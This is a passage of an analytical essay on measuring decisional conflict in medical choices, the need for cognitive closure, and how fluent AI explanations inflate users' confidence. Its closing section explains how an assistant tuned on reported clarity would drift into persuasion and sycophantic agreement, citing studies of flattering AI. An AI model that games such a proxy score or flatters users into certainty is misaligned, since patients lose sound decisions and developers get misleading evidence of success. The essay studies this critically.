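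The rise after six months is also ambiguous. An aid may have produced a feeling of certainty that wore off, or patients may have experienced side effects that deliberation could not have ruled out. For a man who chose surveillance, a worrying test result could reopen the decision, and his conflict would then be about a new question.

### Measuring at the right time

Many studies measure decisional conflict late enough that commitment to a choice could have affected it. In *Decision-Making in Refractory Overactive Bladder*, patients filled in the DCS after reviewing a decision aid and attending a follow-up consultation. A low score could be due to the aid, the doctor's advice or having settled on a treatment.

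Measuring conflict before and after an intervention is better but does not solve the problem. Seriously ill patients in *Short Graphic Values History Tool for decision making during serious illness* had scores for decisional conflict 6.7 points lower after an exercise about their values than before it (confidence interval 2.3 to 11.1). The score for unclear values fell most, as one would hope. But without a comparison group, we cannot tell how far the scores would have fallen without the exercise.

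The fall in decisional conflict can be substantial. *Decision coaching for healthy women with BRCA1/2 pathogenic variants* reports a randomized trial with 389 women whose genes put them at higher risk of cancer. Twelve weeks after enrollment, average conflict scores had fallen in both the coached group and the control group. They fell further with coaching, and the difference remained at six months. Without a control group, the whole fall in the coached women's scores would have seemed to come from coaching.

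A control group removes the effect of commitment only if similar numbers in each group have committed. Suppose that an aid teaches patients nothing but encourages them to get on with the decision, and that choosing lowers a patient's score from 40 to 25. By the follow-up, 70 percent of patients with the aid have chosen, compared with 40 percent of the control group:

- Average with the aid: 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 40 = 29.5
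- Average without it: 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 40 = 34

The aid appears to reduce conflict by 4.5 points, although nobody has deliberated any better. Comparing only the patients who have chosen could correct for this, but it brings back a version of Chen and Risen's problem because the aid changes who is in that group. The group now includes some hesitant patients who would otherwise still be undecided, and they may be more conflicted than the rest even after choosing. If so, the aid would look worse than it is.

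It is safer to measure everyone at a fixed point before they choose, such as the morning of the appointment at which they will decide. Both groups then face the same choice on the same schedule, and nobody has formally committed. Researchers should use the 12 items meant for undecided people and also ask how far each person has got in deciding, as *Previsit Preparation for Shared Decision-Making in Lung Cancer Screening in Primary Care* did. The extra question would identify patients who had privately decided before the appointment, but not those who had only begun to interpret the evidence in favour of one option.

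Repeated measurement can then show when the doubt went away. Suppose that Alan, who compared the treatments carefully, and Derek, who avoided the leaflets and finally picked surgery to be done with it, had these scores on the same 12 items:

| When they filled in the scale | Alan | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| After the diagnosis | 60 | 60 |
| Just before choosing | 25 | 55 |
| A month after choosing | 20 | 30 |

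A researcher who had only the first and last scores would see that Alan's fell by 40 points and Derek's by 30, and might conclude that both men had been helped. With the middle score, the researcher could also see that 35 points of Alan's fall came while he was still considering his options, and 25 points of Derek's came after he had stopped. This timing is useful but not conclusive evidence. The surgeon's confidence reassured Brian, so his score would also have fallen before he chose, and Derek may have read the leaflets after signing the form.

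On Ruth Chang's view of options on a par, Colin could also commit himself to surveillance and lose his doubts legitimately. He would still describe the risks of surgery as he did before. If he had reduced dissonance instead, he might overestimate how often surgery causes incontinence. Researchers could look for this by asking patients to estimate the same risks before and after they choose.

Researchers could measure the effect of commitment by adapting Knox and Inkster's comparison. Patients about to sign a consent form would be randomly assigned to fill in the 12 items just before or just after signing. Both groups would have had the same advice and the same time to think, so any reliable difference in their average scores would come from the act of signing.

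## The wish for a definite answer

People can also become sure because they want their uncertainty to end. Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, define the *need for cognitive closure* as a desire for definite knowledge on some issue. The strength of this need varies with the person and the situation.

The need for closure is a wish, certainty is a state, and premature closure is a fault in how someone decided. Each can occur without the others. Derek, who avoided the leaflets, may long for an answer and still be torn. Alan may have longed for one and still stopped at a sensible point. Brian, who agreed to surgery on the spot, may not have been impatient for an answer, since he may never have noticed that he had a choice.

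Kruglanski (2004), in *The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness*, distinguishes the wish for any firm answer from the wish for a particular one. A college admissions officer wants to know an applicant's exam result, whatever it is, while the applicant's mother wants to hear that it is good. A patient can have both wishes at once if he wants someone to tell him what to do and also wants to hear that he will be fine.

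The second wish can make people less critical of good news. In a 1998 experiment that Kruglanski describes, Ditto and colleagues told all the participants that they had tested positive for an enzyme. Half heard that it protected against a disease of the pancreas, and half that it made the disease more likely. The researchers added that unusual blood sugar could cause false results, telling some participants that this was fairly likely and others that it was unlikely. People who had received bad news thought the test was less accurate when they had been told false results were likely, while people who had received good news rated it as equally accurate either way.

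### Seizing and freezing

According to Kruglanski and Webster, people who need closure want an answer as soon as possible, so they *seize* on the first one that seems usable. They also want to keep it, so they *freeze* on it, resisting revision. If Brian did want an answer badly, he would have seized on the surgeon's recommendation because it came first. A leaflet about radiotherapy the next day would then have seemed irrelevant. Janis and Mann's hypervigilant person also takes the first way out, but in a panic, whereas the need for closure can affect someone who is merely tired or bored.

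In Kruglanski's theory, the need for closure rises with the benefits of having an answer and the drawbacks of not having one. A deadline raises it, and so does anything that makes thinking unpleasant, such as noise, fatigue, alcohol or a dull task. It falls when people fear making a serious mistake or expect to have to justify their decision. Kruglanski assumes that these influences work outside awareness, so people feel they have thought about the right amount whether they stop early or carry on. If he is right, asking patients whether they have thought enough about a decision would not identify those who stopped too soon.

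Fear of making a mistake can keep people's minds open, but Kruglanski expects it to make them more likely to accept an answer when it comes from a source they regard as beyond doubt. If Brian saw his surgeon this way, a warning that the decision was very important might have made him keener to follow the surgeon's advice.

### Measuring the need

*Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (Webster and Kruglanski, 1994) introduced the Need for Closure Scale, a 42-item questionnaire covering five facets: preference for order, desire for predictability, decisiveness, discomfort with ambiguity and closed-mindedness. One item reads "I dislike unpredictable situations", and another "I do not usually consult many different options before forming my own view".

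The *Attitude, Belief and Experience Survey*, a form researchers use to administer the scale, has scoring instructions that call for comparing the top and bottom quarters of scorers. This makes differences easier to detect, but it can exaggerate how much the need for closure matters among people in general, because it leaves out the middle half. The form also has five extra items, such as "I have never hurt another person's feelings", to catch people who describe themselves too favourably.

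In 1997, Neuberg, Judice and West argued that the scale measures two unrelated things, because the decisiveness items formed one factor and the other four facets formed a second. They therefore considered the total score illegitimate. They also found it hard to distinguish the scale from an existing measure of people's need for structure. Kruglanski and four colleagues replied in *Psychological theory testing versus psychometric nay saying* that neither finding contradicted their theory. They had a good answer to the second criticism, since they regarded the two questionnaires as measures of the same thing. The first criticism was harder to dismiss, because people with the same total may have little in common if two parts of the scale are unrelated.

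Arne Roets and Alain Van Hiel later offered a convincing explanation. The decisiveness items measured whether people could reach decisions, not whether they felt a need to. Colin, who finds two treatments almost equally good, might badly want to settle the matter and still describe himself as indecisive. In 2007, Roets and Van Hiel replaced the seven decisiveness items with six about that need and found that the resulting 41 items worked as a single scale. Kruglanski and his colleagues have since called this version an improvement.

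Roets and Van Hiel, in *Item selection and validation of a brief, 15-item version*, also produced a short form. They analysed 1,584 people's answers to the 41 items and kept the three items from each facet that were most closely related to the whole. Among 93 people who answered twice, a month apart, the two scores correlated at 0.79 for the short form and 0.87 for the long one. The short form's correlations with other traits, such as authoritarianism, were almost the same as the long form's, as expected when the 15 answers came from the full questionnaire. The researchers acknowledge that the short form still needed testing on its own.

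A single underlying factor accounted for 37 percent of the variation in answers to the short form and 23 percent for the long form. Most of the variation in both forms therefore came from something other than a shared need for closure, although adding up many items reduces this problem.

None of these items refers directly to seizing or freezing. *Psychometric Properties of the Need for Cognitive Closure Scale in a Peruvian Sample* describes a 14-item version that does, which Pierro and Kruglanski developed in 2005. It has seven items on urgency and seven on permanence, and its scores correlate at 0.93 with those from the original scale.

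### Raising the need in experiments

These questionnaires measure how much a person usually wants closure. To find out how wanting closure affects a particular judgement, researchers have increased that desire in experiments and observed how people use information.

*The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences* (Kruglanski and Freund, 1983) reports three experiments on time pressure with high school students and trainee teachers. The first tested the *primacy effect*, the tendency to base an impression of someone mostly on what is learned first. Time pressure strengthened this effect, and expecting to have to account for the judgement weakened it. Time pressure also made people rely more on ethnic stereotypes and, when estimating a quantity, on the number they started from.

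Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996), in *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, found stronger primacy effects among students who were tired from a long final examination than among students who were not. Examinations also cause stress, and stress led Keinan's students to skip alternatives, so tiredness may not have been the only cause.

Time pressure and fatigue might also make it harder for people to think, without changing what they want. Two findings suggest that motivation matters as well. Expecting to justify a judgement weakened the primacy effect, though it gave people no extra time or energy. In Webster and Kruglanski's research, people who scored high on the Need for Closure Scale also showed stronger primacy effects, without pressure from the experimenters. This second finding is weaker evidence because the research used the original scale, which partly measured the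 ability to decide.

The need for closure also affects which information people look for. In a 1988 study by Kruglanski and Mayseless, participants had to judge whether someone was an architect. Those with a high need for closure tended to ask about features typical of architects, such as creativity, even though painters are creative too. Those who wanted to avoid closure tended to ask about features that distinguish an architect from a painter, such as mathematical ability. A patient in a hurry to settle on surgery might similarly ask whether it can cure his cancer. The answer would be encouraging, but radiotherapy can cure it too, so he would need to ask how the two treatments differ.

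### Surer after thinking less

Kruglanski reports that people who had considered less felt more sure across several experiments, which raised the need for closure with time pressure, noise, a dull task or instructions that praised clear-cut opinions. *What makes you so sure?* (Mayseless and Kruglanski, 1987) used the instructions, and also found that a high need for closure made people think of fewer explanations.

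Kruglanski attributes people's confidence in an answer to having few alternatives in mind. This is plausible, though confidence could also come first and make people stop looking for alternatives. His explanation might account for why the business students in Tait's account became less confident when they had only five minutes for a case study. They seem to have known that more complex strategies existed and that they had no time to use them. Time pressure may increase people's confidence unless they are aware of the alternatives they are missing, in which case it may reduce it.

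This is a problem for decisional conflict scales because Brian cannot feel torn between surgery and a treatment he has not thought of. If he filled in the DCS while tired, he might score lower than if he had been alert enough to wonder about other treatments.

### Before and after forming a view

Seizing makes people easier to influence and freezing makes them harder, so the effect of a high need for closure should depend on whether a person already has an answer. In 1993, Kruglanski, Webster and Klem tested this by having people discuss a legal case with someone who disagreed with them. Only some participants had first received a legal analysis that pointed to a verdict. The researchers used background noise to raise the need for closure. The noise made participants harder to persuade if they had received the analysis and easier to persuade if they had not.

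The theory predicts both results, but distraction alone does not easily explain them. Someone who can't concentrate might miss the flaws in an argument and accept it too readily, but this would not make people with a prior view more resistant.

It also has implications for an AI assistant that answers at once. Suppose Derek, worn out and worried, asks a chatbot late at night whether he should have surgery. If it immediately recommends surgery, he has no view of his own yet and good reason to want the question settled. He is likely to seize on the answer and interpret whatever he reads next in light of it. If he had first worked out what he dreaded most, he would have had his own reasons to weigh against the recommendation.

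Thinking first also has a risk. If the chatbot asked Brian which treatment he preferred before telling him anything, he would say surgery, and he might then resist what it told him about incontinence. A *reflection assistant* (an AI system meant to help a person think through a choice and form their own view) would probably do better to ask about his hopes and fears before asking which option he prefers. His answers would help him judge the options without committing him to one. But people who badly want an answer may find such questions irritating and turn to a chatbot that gives them one.

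Derek's score could fall just because he feels relieved. Suppose he starts with the subscale scores from his earlier questionnaire, 75 for feeling informed, 50 for values clarity, 25 for support and 75 for uncertainty. His total on the 12 items for undecided people is 56.3. The chatbot's answer makes him feel sure, so his uncertainty score drops to 25 and his total to 43.8, although he would admit that he knows no more than before. If the answer also makes him feel that he knows his options, his score for feeling informed might drop to 25 as well, and his total to 31.3.

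There is little direct evidence on any of this from chatbot users. The experiments on seizing and freezing predate chatbots, and their participants mostly formed impressions of strangers, made estimates or discussed cases in which they had no personal stake. A patient might be more careful than these participants because he has to live with the result, or less careful because he is frightened.

Researchers could test the prediction by giving people a choice between two equally reasonable options in an imaginary medical case. They would measure each person's need for closure, then randomly assign an assistant to recommend one option or the other, either immediately or after the person had written down what mattered to them. If the recommendation had no influence, about 50 people in 100 would choose the recommended option. If 80 did, that would be consistent with 60 people following the recommendation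 and the other 40 splitting evenly between the options. On Kruglanski's theory, the recommendation should have the most influence when it comes immediately and the person's need for closure is high.

### When a quick answer is good enough

Wanting an answer is not a defect. As Kruglanski points out, the search for relevant information has no natural end, and some people err by searching for too long. He mentions the expert who enjoys the search more than the answer and so responds to a simple question with a long analysis.

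Taking the first acceptable answer is sensible when the stakes are low, as in choosing between two convenient appointment times, or when delay is dangerous, as in a medical emergency. An assistant that insisted on ten minutes of reflection would be a nuisance in the first case and could endanger the patient in the second.

Tiredness also partly excuses seizing on an answer, because thinking takes more effort when a person is tired. But Derek has weeks to decide about his cancer, so he could go to bed and return to the question in the morning, when thinking would be easier.

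Freezing can also be useful. If Colin has settled on surveillance after careful thought, he gains little by reopening the question every evening. Kruglanski adds that people can often reopen a question when they notice that their answer may be harming them. This makes quick closure safer when a choice is reversible. A man who accepts surveillance within a minute can reconsider after any later test. Brian can still change his mind before his operation, but only if something makes him doubt his answer in time.

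## AI explanations and fluent answers that raise confidence

Derek, the patient who has avoided the leaflets, could become sure about surgery even if he were in no hurry for an answer. Suppose he asks a chatbot what the operation involves and receives six clear, well-organized paragraphs. He then feels that he understands his situation, and he now agrees with the DCS item "I know the risks and side effects of each option", although he asked about only one option. His confidence may come from having learned a lot, or mostly from how easy the text was to read.

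### Accuracy, confidence and trust

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to measure three things. *Accuracy* is the share of a person's final answers that are right. *Confidence* is how sure he is of those answers. *Trust* is how likely he thinks the system is to be right, either in general or on a particular question.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Participants had ChatGPT-4o open beside the problems and had to send it at least one message about each. On average, they got 13.0 problems right but thought they had got 16.5. They also thought ChatGPT alone would have got nearly 18, but it averaged 13.7.

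They therefore overestimated their own scores by about 3.5 problems and ChatGPT's by about 4. The second error could explain much of the first, because someone who copies most of ChatGPT's answers and thinks it is nearly always right will think they did well too.

Confidence can be wrong in two ways. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right, so a person who is 80 percent sure of each answer is well calibrated if 80 percent of them are right. *Discrimination* is how much more confident a person is when right than when wrong, and is unrelated to the discrimination of a questionnaire item. A common measure of it is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, and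 an AUC of 1 means that it separates them perfectly. The average AUC in the ChatGPT study was 0.62. Participants rated their confidence at 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong.

### Why easy reading can feel like understanding

*Processing fluency* is how easily a person takes something in. People tend to treat this ease as a sign that they understand what they are reading. It is often a fair sign, since familiar subjects are easier to read about. But a good writer or an AI language model can make a text easy to read whether or not it is correct or complete. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which fluent explanations made readers think they understood more when their comprehension had not improved.

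Difficulty also prompts people to check themselves. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how instant, fluent answers remove this cue, especially for novices. The review collected negative effects by design, so it does not show how common the problem is.

A related idea is the *illusion of explanatory depth*, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. They asked people to rate their understanding of how various things work, explain those workings in detail, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, add that adults judge their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately than their knowledge of explanations.

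Patients can't always judge how well they know the risks of a treatment, even though these risks are facts. They can't test themselves on risks they have never heard of, and many in the DECISIONS survey misjudged what they knew.

People can have the illusion of explanatory depth about things they have merely lived with, even if they have read nothing about them. A chatbot could prolong the illusion by doing the explaining, because users would then never try to explain the thing themselves and notice what they don't understand. A polished answer may also seem complete, which would make the user less likely to wonder what it leaves out.

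### Longer answers and trust in a model

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell from a model's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. Each participant read answers to 40 questions, either trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to its answer, which users do not normally see.

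The models' probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The probabilities therefore contained usable information about the models' mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to write explanations of different lengths. With GPT-3.5, the median was 115 words for the long explanations and 34 for the short ones. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People trusted the short explanations more than this bare answer, and the long ones most. But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations, where the average AUC was 0.54, than with the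 bare answers, where it was 0.57.

A longer explanation from a model doesn't deserve more weight if the model would have written 115 words in support of any answer. Giving more weight to length is reasonable when the writer is human, because people usually have more to say about things they know.

These results concern trust in the model rather than people's confidence in their own answers, but the two are probably closely linked. When participants then answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini, are also old. Newer ones would make fewer mistakes on the same questions, so the same level of trust would be better justified. But if they also write better, people could find the remaining mistakes harder to recognize.

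### How well people think they did

*AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Aalto University's news release about the ChatGPT study, attributes participants' overestimates to AI use. The first experiment could not show that AI was the cause, because everyone in it used ChatGPT. For a second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues recruited a group who solved the same problems without AI, and promised both groups extra money for accurate estimates of their scores.

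The 245 people with ChatGPT averaged 13.31 correct answers and thought they had 17.13, an overestimate of 3.82. The 207 people without it averaged 9.71 and thought they had 13.62, an overestimate of 3.91. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between these overestimates runs from 0.9 points smaller with ChatGPT to 0.7 points larger. ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates by about the same amount, so the experiment gives no good evidence that it made them more overconfident.

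The two groups may still have made the error for different reasons. People without AI misjudged their own reasoning, but many of those with AI had done little reasoning themselves. In the first experiment, 59 percent said they relied heavily on ChatGPT, and about three quarters of the messages participants sent were copies of the problem.

Knowing more about AI did not seem to help people estimate their scores accurately. Those who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more (correlation 0.21). But people rated both their understanding and their performance themselves, so some of them may think well of their own abilities in general.

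### Adding an explanation to an answer

Researchers have to separate an AI's explanations from its answers to find out what the explanations do. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, did this with visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern. Their 27 participants answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced a different system.

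| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The answer improved people's accuracy without raising their confidence, while the explanation raised only their confidence. We would expect this if an explanation can make people feel they understand something when they don't.

However, the experiment was small, and confidence rose by only 0.2 points. The explanation always came last. Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker found that repeatedly expressing an attitude can make it feel clearer, and giving the same answer a third time might have a similar effect. A group that looked at the puzzle again without an explanation would have shown how much of the rise came from repetition.

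Fernandes and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in 2026, with 559 people and ten LSAT problems. They chose problems on which the AI was right exactly half the time. One group saw only the AI's answers. A second also saw a summary of its *reasoning trace*, the intermediate text that some models produce before they answer. A third saw the full trace first and had to press a button to see the answer.

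| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (out of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Own estimate of problems solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Average confidence in each answer | 81% | 83% | 81% |
| Trust in the system (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The confidence figures here come from adding each group's average overconfidence to its accuracy. Summaries raised trust a little without raising accuracy, and they did not reliably raise confidence, meaning people's estimates of their own scores.

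People shown the full traces were the most overconfident because they solved fewer problems than the other groups and did not notice. They felt no surer than the others. The length of the traces may not have been the cause, since the full-trace group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, while the others used GPT-5. The two models gave equally accurate answers to these problems, but gpt-oss-20b may have explained them less clearly.

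The researchers found that people who enjoyed using the system more tended to overestimate their scores more, and that enjoyment explained the overestimates better than trust did. They suggest that people mistook a smooth experience for a good performance. This is plausible, but participants rated their enjoyment after the task, so believing they had done well may have made them enjoy it more.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) helps explain why AI explanations often fail to improve accuracy. In a study of 1,626 people, explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. This improved their accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong, so overall accuracy changed little.

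### When help improves both

AI assistance can also leave people better calibrated. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people who could use language models for computer-based biology tasks did better and felt more confident than people who could not. When participants said they were 100 percent confident, those with language models scored about 45 percent on average, and those without scored about 35 percent. Both groups were still badly overconfident.

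Calibration can improve because accuracy rises faster than confidence. If a person's accuracy rises from 30 to 50 percent while his confidence rises from 70 to 80 percent, his overconfidence falls from 40 points to 30, although he may be no better at noticing when he is wrong. The improvement still matters, because more of users' confidence is justified when their assistant is usually right.

Using AI also does not always make people overestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average, people in every group underestimated their scores, by 0.93 points without AI and 0.53 points with AI alone. The five groups did not differ reliably in these errors or in how well people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Whether people overestimate or underestimate themselves may therefore depend more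 on the task than on the assistant.

Cohen and colleagues, who also tested 80 people on LSAT problems, provide the clearest case of a helpful explanation. All four groups saw an AI's answers, which were right 60 percent of the time. People who also saw an explanation by GPT-5 were right 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 48.5 percent for people who saw only the answer. They accepted more of the AI's correct answers (89 against 62.5 percent) and corrected more of its mistakes (47.5 against 27.5 percent). They rated the explanations highly for clarity and understanding, and their higher accuracy seems to justify those ratings.

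One likely reason for the difference between the puzzles and the LSAT problems is that the LSAT explanations were easier to check. An LSAT problem is a short written argument, so readers can compare each step of the explanation with the text. With a visual puzzle, they have to match a verbal description to a pattern of shapes, and they may accept the description because it sounds right. In a separate experiment with such puzzles, people who read a language model's explanations corrected 16 percent of its mistakes, while people who instead saw the probability of each option corrected 37.5 percent. This difference was just short of statistical significance.

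This cannot be the whole explanation, because summaries of GPT-5's reasoning did not help people with the LSAT problems in the larger experiment. Cohen and colleagues' answer-only group did worse than if they had copied the AI every time, so they had a lot to gain from being convinced when it was right. But the answer-only group in the larger experiment already did better than the AI. The size of the benefit in Cohen and colleagues' study is also uncertain, because each group had only 20 people.

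Feedback also affects how much people trust an AI assistant. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions on science, probability and logic, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. One assistant argued for the right answer in the early conversations, and another always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they later trusted the helpful assistant 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent. Without this feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 percent.

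So people could learn which assistant to trust, but not from the conversations alone. The conversations were also much more persuasive than the assistant's answer stated in one line, which suggests that people responded to what the assistants said as well as to the fact that an AI had answered.

### Stating uncertainty and giving both sides

If confident wording makes people too trusting, explanations could express uncertainty when the model's confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues found that this wording strongly affected people's trust in an answer, which was lowest when the explanation began with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure".

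The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's own probability. They kept only the ratings from cases in which the wording happened to match, without running a new experiment. In these cases, people's trust was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Accurate information about a model's uncertainty can still be useful, because it can help people see when it may be worth asking someone else. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of being right about a question with four options, and the other three options share the remaining 70 percent equally, at about 23 percent each. A person who knows nothing about the subject should still choose the model's answer, but without much confidence.

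The way a model displays uncertainty can affect people's trust in the model differently from their confidence in their own answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared four interfaces, including ones that marked uncertainty on individual tokens (small pieces of text), on relations, or on the answer as a whole. People's confidence in the model's answers did not differ reliably between the four. But people who saw uncertainty marked on tokens were more confident in their own answers than people who saw it marked on relations, a difference that an evaluation would have missed if it measured only trust.

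Another approach is to explain more than one answer. In a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, an AI judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. For some participants, it highlighted only the words that supported its verdict. For others, it also highlighted words that supported the opposite verdict. People who saw both were less likely to accept wrong recommendations, but their overall accuracy was lower, perhaps because the opposing words also made them doubt correct verdicts. Each group had only 50 people, and highlighted words are much simpler than the arguments a chatbot could give for and against an operation.

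An assistant can also make users do some of the explaining. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested several designs with 85 people on two learning tasks. "Future-self explanations" brought people's perceived understanding closest to their actual understanding, but also took more effort. We would expect this from Rozenblit and Keil's work if explaining something shows people what they do not know. People learned the most with guided hints, so the design that gives people the most accurate view of their knowledge may not be the one that teaches them the most.

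### From right answers to personal choices

Nearly all these tasks have a correct answer, and none of the experiments asked people to make a preference-sensitive decision or measured their decisional conflict. The results apply most directly to the factual beliefs behind such a decision, like how often surgery causes severe incontinence, whether radiotherapy can cure the cancer and how much harm a few months' delay would do. If Derek reads a fluent explanation that gives a wrong figure or leaves out radiotherapy, he could feel well informed for the same reasons as the people in these experiments.

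He may be less able than they were to discover the mistake. He cannot check a complication rate by reasoning about it, as he could check an LSAT argument. Feedback would come late and tell him little. If he has surgery and remains continent, he still won't know whether the risk was 9 in 100 or 30 in 100, or how he would have done with another treatment. But he has more reason than a paid participant to take care, and he can ask a doctor.

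A simple experiment could test whether fluency affects decisional conflict scores. Researchers would randomly assign patients to read the same facts about each treatment either as polished prose or as a plain list, then give them a knowledge test and the DCS. If the patients who read the prose felt better informed but did no better on the knowledge test, the prose would have lowered their DCS scores without teaching them more.

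Weighing values is different because there is no correct answer. Colin isn't wrong to dread incontinence as much as untreated cancer, so it makes no sense to calculate his accuracy or calibration on that point. Fluent text could still affect how sure he feels. If a chatbot told him that he clearly valued peace of mind above all, he might recognize himself in the description and report greater values clarity, as students did when a computer gave them invented feedback about their values. The description might also be a good one that he had struggled to put into words. To find out, the chatbot could ask him whether he still agrees with it when he thinks about living with incontinence.

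Statements of uncertainty also need more care in these decisions. "I am 70 percent sure that surgery is best for you" combines doubt about the medical facts with a guess about what Colin cares about. It would be clearer to tell him how reliable the complication rates are and, separately, that the best choice depends on how much he would mind each complication.

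## Why an assistant could improve the score and not the decision

A fluent answer can make someone surer even if nobody designed it to. Suppose a company wants its reflection assistant to leave users with as little decisional conflict as possible. Thousands of users fill in the DCS after talking to the assistant, and the company adjusts the assistant to give more of the replies that preceded low scores. The DCS score is then a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that developers optimize in place of what they want, which here is good decisions.

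The argument against doing this runs as follows:

1. People report more clarity after reassurance or one-sided argument, as well as after careful deliberation.
2. Reassurance and one-sided argument often raise reported clarity with less time and effort than deliberation does.
3. An assistant optimized for reported clarity will come to rely on whatever raises it most cheaply.
4. Reported clarity can therefore rise without any improvement in people's decisions.

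Nelson and colleagues objected to lowering decisional conflict because good deliberation may increase it. An assistant creates a further risk because it could learn to lower conflict by steering people away from deliberation, even if nobody at the company intended that.

### A ten-minute session

Suppose that a session lasts ten minutes, which the assistant divides between *q* minutes of balanced discussion and *p* minutes of persuasion. In balanced discussion, it goes through the options and their harms and asks what the person cares about. In persuasion, it tells him that the option he already leans towards is the right one. Suppose also that

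reported clarity = 2*q* + 5*p*

decision quality = 3*q* − *p*

Clarity and decision quality are in arbitrary units, and higher is better for both. A minute of persuasion raises clarity more than a minute of discussion does, but it makes the decision slightly worse because the person becomes less likely to notice a problem.

| Minutes of discussion | Minutes of persuasion | Reported clarity | Decision quality |
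|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 8 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| 5 | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 50 | −10 |

Each minute moved from discussion to persuasion raises clarity by 3 points and lowers decision quality by 4. A developer who maximized clarity would end up with ten minutes of persuasion and the lowest decision quality.

A validation study could easily fail to warn the developer about this. Suppose that, before any optimization, the assistant always spends 80 percent of its time on discussion and 20 percent on persuasion, but some users stay longer than others:

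| Length of session | Reported clarity | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 13 | 11 |
| 10 minutes | 26 | 22 |
| 15 minutes | 39 | 33 |
| 20 minutes | 52 | 44 |

Clarity and quality are perfectly correlated in these sessions because longer sessions contain more discussion and more persuasion, always in the same proportion. Optimization changes that proportion. A researcher could reasonably predict from these sessions that a clarity of 50 would come with a quality of about 42, but the assistant that only persuades reaches a clarity of 50 with a quality of −10.

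The same caution applies to evidence for the DCS. O'Connor found that people with lower scores knew slightly more, but nobody had been trying to lower the scores by whatever means worked. Even a much stronger correlation would not show whether lower scores would still go with greater knowledge once someone tried to lower them that way.

In the model, clarity rises in a straight line, so even a tiny advantage for persuasion would make it fill the whole session. This is an exaggeration, because reassurance probably stops working after a while. If only the first four minutes of persuasion affected clarity, the best score would come from four minutes of persuasion and six of discussion, with a clarity of 32 and a quality of 14. The person would still decide better than without the assistant, but would gain less than half of what ten minutes of discussion could have given him.

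The argument also holds if persuasion does no harm. Ten minutes of persuasion that had no effect on quality would still produce a clarity of 50 and no improvement in the decision. But the argument does depend on persuasion raising clarity faster than discussion does. If discussion were faster, optimizing for clarity would lead to good discussions.

### Agreement and certainty

The best evidence that reassurance makes people surer comes from research on *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with an AI model. One version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and another did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who talked to the endorsing version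 rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who talked to the other version. They were also half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

The researchers found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider his point of view. People may therefore have become surer partly because they had less to take into account. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the research in *Science*, reporting three experiments with 2,405 participants.

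Feeling in the right about a quarrel differs from feeling clear about a treatment. The comparison also does not show how much endorsement made people surer and how much criticism made them less sure. This hardly matters to a developer who optimizes for certainty, however, because the endorsing version scores higher either way.

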